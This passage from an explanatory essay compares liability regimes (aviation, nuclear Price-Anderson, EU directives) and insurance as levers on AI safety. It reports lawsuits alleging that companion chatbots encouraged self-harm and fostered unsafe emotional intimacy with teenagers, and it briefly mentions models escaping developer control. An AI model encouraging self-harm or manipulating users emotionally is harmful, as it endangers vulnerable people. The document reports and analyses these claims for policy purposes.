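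American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna blamed liability when it stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, although fuel prices and a glut of used aircraft also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that planes had fewer accidents once they passed the age limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. A business that deploys an AI agent also controls much of the risk, so placing all the liability on the developer could make the business careless.

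### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, while a government study put the worst possible property damage at $7 billion. Power companies would not build reactors on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

Today the industry pays. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor:

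$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

Victims of a serious nuclear accident in the United States don't have to prove negligence, but they depend on Congress for any compensation beyond the liability cap. No American accident has come near the cap. Claims from Three Mile Island cost about $71 million. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, however, has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American cap.

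Critics call the cap on nuclear liability a subsidy that gives operators less reason to prevent accidents, since others bear any damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at more than $20 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008. There have been too few large accidents to show which estimate is closer.

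Defenders reply that an operator still has a lot to lose, as Three Mile Island's owner did when it lost a new reactor and faced a cleanup costing about $1 billion. The shared pool and the insurance premiums linked to INPO's grades also give operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety.

Japan's experience gives some support to defenders of the American cap on nuclear liability. Japanese law set no cap, yet Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, did not build adequate defences after its own staff calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres. The government then had to finance the compensation. Unlimited liability has little effect on a company that can't pay the damages. Nobody has isolated the American cap's effect on safety, because it covers every power reactor in the country and federal regulators set the standards for all of them.

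### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that its app was not a product and that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. She declined at that stage to call the output speech. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused the death. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

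Most of the new suits target OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases before one San Francisco judge. The families say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The company also faces a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans.

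Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The complaints mention its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and Iowa added a claim about its testing of autonomous agents. A promise that carried no penalty when OpenAI made it could still cost the company money, and an incident that California's reporting law missed may still reach a court. The lawsuits may also lead companies to make fewer promises.

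The companies have changed their products since the suits began. Character.AI announced new safeguards when Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide. That October it reported that an updated model gave unsuitable answers in sensitive mental health conversations 65–80% less often. Kentucky's attorney general has accused Character.AI of encouraging self-harm in chats from 2025. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour a year later (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

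The timing suggests that the lawsuits sped up these changes, but the companies also faced other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them the next month, and both companies were getting bad publicity. Nobody has shown that fewer young people have come to harm, and no public evidence links these suits to precautions against catastrophic risks.

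A settlement can make the link between liability and a company's safety changes much clearer. In August 2026 Meta agreed to sweeping child-safety changes on its social networks (Wilkins 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). The states suing OpenAI make similar claims and could seek similar terms.

Character.AI has become a small example of the judgment-proof problem. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at over $50 million. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related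 liabilities", so the lawsuits were at most one cause. Anyone who wins damages from it now will probably have to share what is left with its other creditors.

### Europe drops one liability law and keeps another

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems whose workings they could not inspect. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company disproved it. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had called the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act. Supporters replied that victims would now face differing national laws.

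A revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury or property damage. European law has largely settled the question OpenAI and the families are arguing about in San Francisco. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, for example by a hiring tool, which the abandoned proposal could have helped victims prove.

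### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Ordinary business policies long covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability forms offered insurers optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. For example, one badly adjusted AI inspection system could approve thousands of faulty goods before anybody noticed. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

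It isn't clear how many insurers use AI exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use them, but even one of the people who wrote the forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September think-tank report which found that most policies still did not mention AI.

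Other insurers sell AI cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits. Most companies have not bought such a policy, according to Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells risk data to underwriters (interviewed in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

When an insurer excludes a risk from coverage, the company loses an insurer that might have demanded precautions, but it also has to pay for its own mistakes. The second effect should matter more for a rich company, and neither has much effect on a company with no assets to lose. Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that it had done little to improve security, partly because insurers struggled to learn which precautions prevented losses.

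### Making developers pay for catastrophic risk

One remedy is to require developers to hold enough insurance or assets before they may train or release a powerful model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to reduce it when they can't. Compulsory insurance may also shut out small companies whose work would have been worthwhile. AI insurers can't easily observe how careful a developer is, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will escape its developer's control.

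The insurance market is also too small to cover a $1 trillion loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one source put the figure far lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of such a loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital between them that year.

In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed strict but capped liability for frontier AI developers, with compulsory insurance, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Developers might then monitor one another as nuclear operators do. But a pool of about five frontier companies would raise much less than a pool of 95 reactors unless each company paid far more. These companies also compete fiercely and guard their secrets, which could make mutual monitoring difficult. The cap would also revive the debate over whether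 limiting liability subsidizes the industry.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts charge for catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm

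$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happens

The developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk while it is still in business and able to pay. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The calculation depends on a probability that no court knows how to estimate. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right sum would be $1 billion. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the actual damages or more would be constitutional. If the accident itself did $100 million of damage, a punitive award of $10 billion would be 100 times the actual damages.

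Heavy damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them, which is why aviation offers immunity instead. A legislature could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, but too large a reduction would defeat the purpose of the damages. The scheme would also impose no damages for a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by a smaller accident.
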